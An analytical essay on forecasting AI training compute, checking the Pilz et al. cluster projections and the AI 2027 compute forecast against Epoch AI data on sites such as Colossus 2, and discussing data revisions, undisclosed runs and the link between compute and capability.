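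Growth in training compute may slow soon. Epoch AI found that training runs for the largest language models get about 1.4 times longer each year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. Developers would reach that limit around 2027. If training times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and the two-year forecast would fall from 1.25 × 10²⁸ to 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers could make up for this by using more chips.

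### A projection for 2030 and an early check

Pilz and colleagues projected their trends in GPU clusters forward to June 2030. By then, the leading cluster would have 2 million chips, use $200 billion worth of hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. They started from xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and applied a yearly growth rate to each quantity. Their published figures reflect exactly five years of growth, as if Colossus had reached that size in June 2025. Counting from March would raise the projected computing speed by about a quarter at every date.

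Pilz and colleagues thought chips and money would probably be available for the projected cluster. Its two million chips would be between 1 and 27 percent of production in 2030, and OpenAI had already announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on Stargate over four years. They saw power as the main obstacle, because the cluster would need 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. A separate analysis by Epoch AI considered campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts likely to be possible by 2030. Pilz and colleagues expected companies to respond by spreading training over several sites. The projection for a single cluster could then be too high even if training runs kept growing as expected.

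They also published values for each June before 2030, so it is possible to compare their first projection with Colossus 2:

| Measure | Projected for June 2026 | Colossus 2 on 15 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 300,000 | At least 440,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power | 600 megawatts, with cooling | 946 megawatts, without cooling |
| Hardware cost | $14 billion | About $25 billion |

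The chip count comes from a SpaceX stock market filing, which lists 110,000 GB200 processors and at least 330,000 GB300s. The cost estimate uses Epoch AI's standard figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for computing equipment. The site was well ahead of the projection by every measure.

The result looks quite different on other dates. This table starts from 200,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 and applies growth of 2.5 times a year:

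| Date | Trend | Largest recorded site | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | 500,000 | 490,000 (Meta Prometheus) | 2% below |
| Mid-June 2026 | 650,000 | 1,112,000 (Colossus 2) | 70% above |
| Start of November 2026 | 920,000 | 1,112,000 (Colossus 2) | 21% above |
| Start of December 2026 | 990,000 | 1,475,000 (Colossus 2, newer estimate) | 48% above |

The trend line rises smoothly, but a site grows in jumps, when its owner switches on another group of chips. The result of a single check therefore depends partly on how recently that happened. The November check is still useful evidence that growth of 2.5 times a year was not far too high an estimate for the first 20 months. But those months are less than a third of the forecast period, which runs to June 2030, and the hardest part, finding several gigawatts of power for one site, is still to come.

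It also does not establish the right rate for the remaining years. Epoch AI fitted a line to only ten points from its own records of the largest data center and found growth of 3.3 times a year. When it randomly varied the data to reflect its uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. Over five years, the difference between 2.5 and 3.3 times a year compounds to a factor of four.

The check also compares datasets that count different units. Pilz and colleagues counted single clusters, while Epoch AI now counts whole data centers, which may contain several clusters. The SpaceX filing describes Colossus 2 as two clusters and a further expansion. If the expansion is a separate cluster of 220,000 chips, it has about 556,000 H100-equivalents, 40 percent below the November trend. The projection would then look too high instead of too low.

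Better searching can also make growth look faster, because the older dataset missed some of the largest sites. The older dataset's growth rate is for the ten fastest clusters at any time, while the check uses only the fastest.

The units differ too. The projection measures H100-equivalents at 16 bits, while the data center records use 8 bits. This makes no difference here because the H100 and the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 both run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s either way.

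### Compute in AI 2027

Some forecasters use compute as one input to a larger forecast. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could take over AI research. Its compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, projects that the world's AI compute will grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Dean got this rate by multiplying expected growth in the number of chips (a factor of 1.65 a year) by improvement per chip (a factor of 1.35 a year).

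Chip sales data suggest that this part of the forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The forecast implies about 18.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold 20.2 million by then, which would make the forecast about 10 percent too low. If those chips took three months to enter use, the fairer comparison is with the March 2026 forecast of 22.5 million, which would be about 10 percent too high.

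Dean also expected a leading company to have 15 to 20 percent of the total by the end of 2027, or 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its compute would have to grow roughly 3 to 3.4 times a year to reach that range. Epoch AI estimates that it grew at least that fast in 2025.

Compute data cannot supply the scenario's most important dates, such as when AI will program better than the best human engineers. To estimate those dates, the AI Futures Project relied heavily on measurements by METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI models can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters then had to judge what task length would be enough and how much harder real work is than the tests. They also estimated, mostly from judgment, that AI with superhuman coding skills would make AI research about five times as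 fast.

In December 2025, the project introduced a new model that makes the role of compute more explicit. In this model, training compute and better software together determine how capable AI is. Software improves as researchers run experiments, which need both compute and labor, and AI gradually supplies more of the labor. Outsiders can check compute growth against public data, but it is much harder to check how much AI speeds up software research, because estimates rely on measurements inside companies, surveys and judgment. The project has since moved its forecast dates both later and earlier, mainly because its view of this speedup changed.

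Forecast dates are much less sensitive to errors in the compute data than to assumptions about how much AI will speed up research. If the world's total compute grows 2.25 times a year, a 10 percent error in that total shifts the forecast by about six weeks. An advance that would take human researchers two years would take 12 months if AI doubled the speed of research and about five months if AI made it five times as fast.

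### Settling forecasts with data that change

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where people assign probabilities to future events, need a source to settle each question. Epoch AI's datasets are an obvious choice for questions about compute, since they are public and few alternatives exist. Their pages can disagree, however, as the estimates of the largest data center show:

| Epoch AI page | Largest site by compute | H100-equivalents |
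|---|---|---|
| Summary of key findings | New Carlisle | About 700,000 |
| Main data center page, 96 sites | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |
| Main data center page, 99 sites | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |
| Trends dashboard, marked 5 November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

Suppose forecasters were asked whether the largest site would exceed 1.2 million H100-equivalents by mid-November. According to the dashboard, the answer would be yes. But a ranking that Epoch AI marked as updated one day later than the dashboard lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of power capacity, which corresponds to 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, so the answer would be no. The dates on the pages don't resolve the discrepancy, because Epoch AI may have changed individual figures later.

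Dates in the records can also change. In the version of the data from about early June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to pass one million H100-equivalents on 1 July. It later recorded that the site had passed that mark by 15 June. The answer to a forecasting question about whether this would happen by 30 June would therefore have changed from a narrow no to a yes. Epoch AI estimates that its dates for the largest sites have an 80 percent chance of being within three months of the true date, so the answer is nearly arbitrary when a question's deadline is this close to the estimated date.

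Duplicate entries are another risk for questions about totals. The same version includes an entry called "TEST for cooling quantities", whose capacities and dates match those of Google's Omaha site. Adding up all the rows would have counted Omaha twice, inflating the total by about 140,000 H100-equivalents by May 2026.

If Epoch AI changes a definition, any forecasting question that uses it changes too. When it reduced the frontier category from the top ten models to the top five, a forecast of the average frontier model's compute became a forecast about a smaller group of larger models. If the answer depends on an entry that Epoch AI later corrects, the question's writer has to decide whether to use the first published value or the corrected one. The corrected value is usually more accurate, but Epoch AI can publish it long after the site has scored the forecasters.

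The most serious case is when a dataset is retired. Epoch AI stopped updating its GPU clusters data in March 2026, so that dataset can't be used to check even the first of Pilz and colleagues' yearly projections, which is for June 2026. The data center database can replace it only with the changes in definition described above.

Question writers can avoid most of these problems by naming the exact file and column, setting the date when someone will save a copy, and choosing a second source in case the first disappears. They should also leave a wide margin between the threshold and the values they expect.

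### Undisclosed training runs

The trend in public compute estimates can flatten because developers stop publishing, even if the real trend continues. If a developer has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the record for training compute has grown by about 4.6 times a year since Gemini Ultra in December 2023. A forecaster who believed Grok 4 held the record would calculate growth of only about 2.2 times a year.

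Compute estimates can be very uncertain even for well-studied models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI gives a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days of training. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilization, the low values imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high values 5.6 × 10²⁶. The high figure would mean that GPT-4.5 used more compute than Grok 4, which came out several months later. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores was only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

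If developers had always hidden half of their largest models, the remaining ones could still show roughly the right growth rate. But disclosure has become worse over time, so the newest part of the trend line is the least reliable. A forecaster can partly avoid this problem by fitting the line only up to mid-2025 and using hardware data after that. For instance, Colossus 2 could do at most about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at 8 bits and 40 percent utilization, so a secret run far above that would have needed more time or several large sites. Hardware data gives an upper limit but doesn't show what anyone actually trained.

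### Selecting successful models

The database mostly covers successful releases that attracted attention, and it rarely includes failed training runs or models that companies used only internally. OpenAI was more selective in 2018 and deliberately chose results that had used a lot of compute. Such a rule can exaggerate growth if researchers apply it more strictly to recent models than to old ones.

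Epoch AI's cost test for notable models has a similar effect on trends across all notable models, because it adds recent models with high compute and almost no early ones. It affects trends among the five or ten largest models less, since models that size would usually qualify in some other way. Those trends are also closer to what most forecasters want to know, but they are little help in estimating what a typical laboratory can afford.

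### Training compute and ability

A forecast of training compute helps predict what AI can do only if the link between compute and capability is fairly stable. That link has changed a good deal since 2024. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best models without special training in reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

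Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew about fivefold a year throughout. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore came with about 9 points of progress before the change and about 20 after it. A forecaster who had projected the compute trend perfectly in September 2024 but used the old relationship would have expected 12 points of progress in two years, compared with the actual figure of about 28.

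Epoch AI argued in 2024 that compute was the best available predictor of broad AI capabilities, and estimated that scale had produced about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade. Both claims predate reasoning models. They may still be roughly right if reinforcement learning, experiments and inference use a lot of compute that the training figures leave out. Compute would then still be a good predictor, but the training figures would be an incomplete measure of it.

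In 2018, OpenAI tracked the compute used to train a single model rather than the capacity of the biggest data center, because it expected training compute to correlate more closely with the capabilities of the best models. Pilz and colleagues expect attention to shift to each company's total computing capacity as training spreads across sites. Epoch AI now publishes these totals for five developers. They may predict model capabilities better than training compute does, but the series is still too short to test that.
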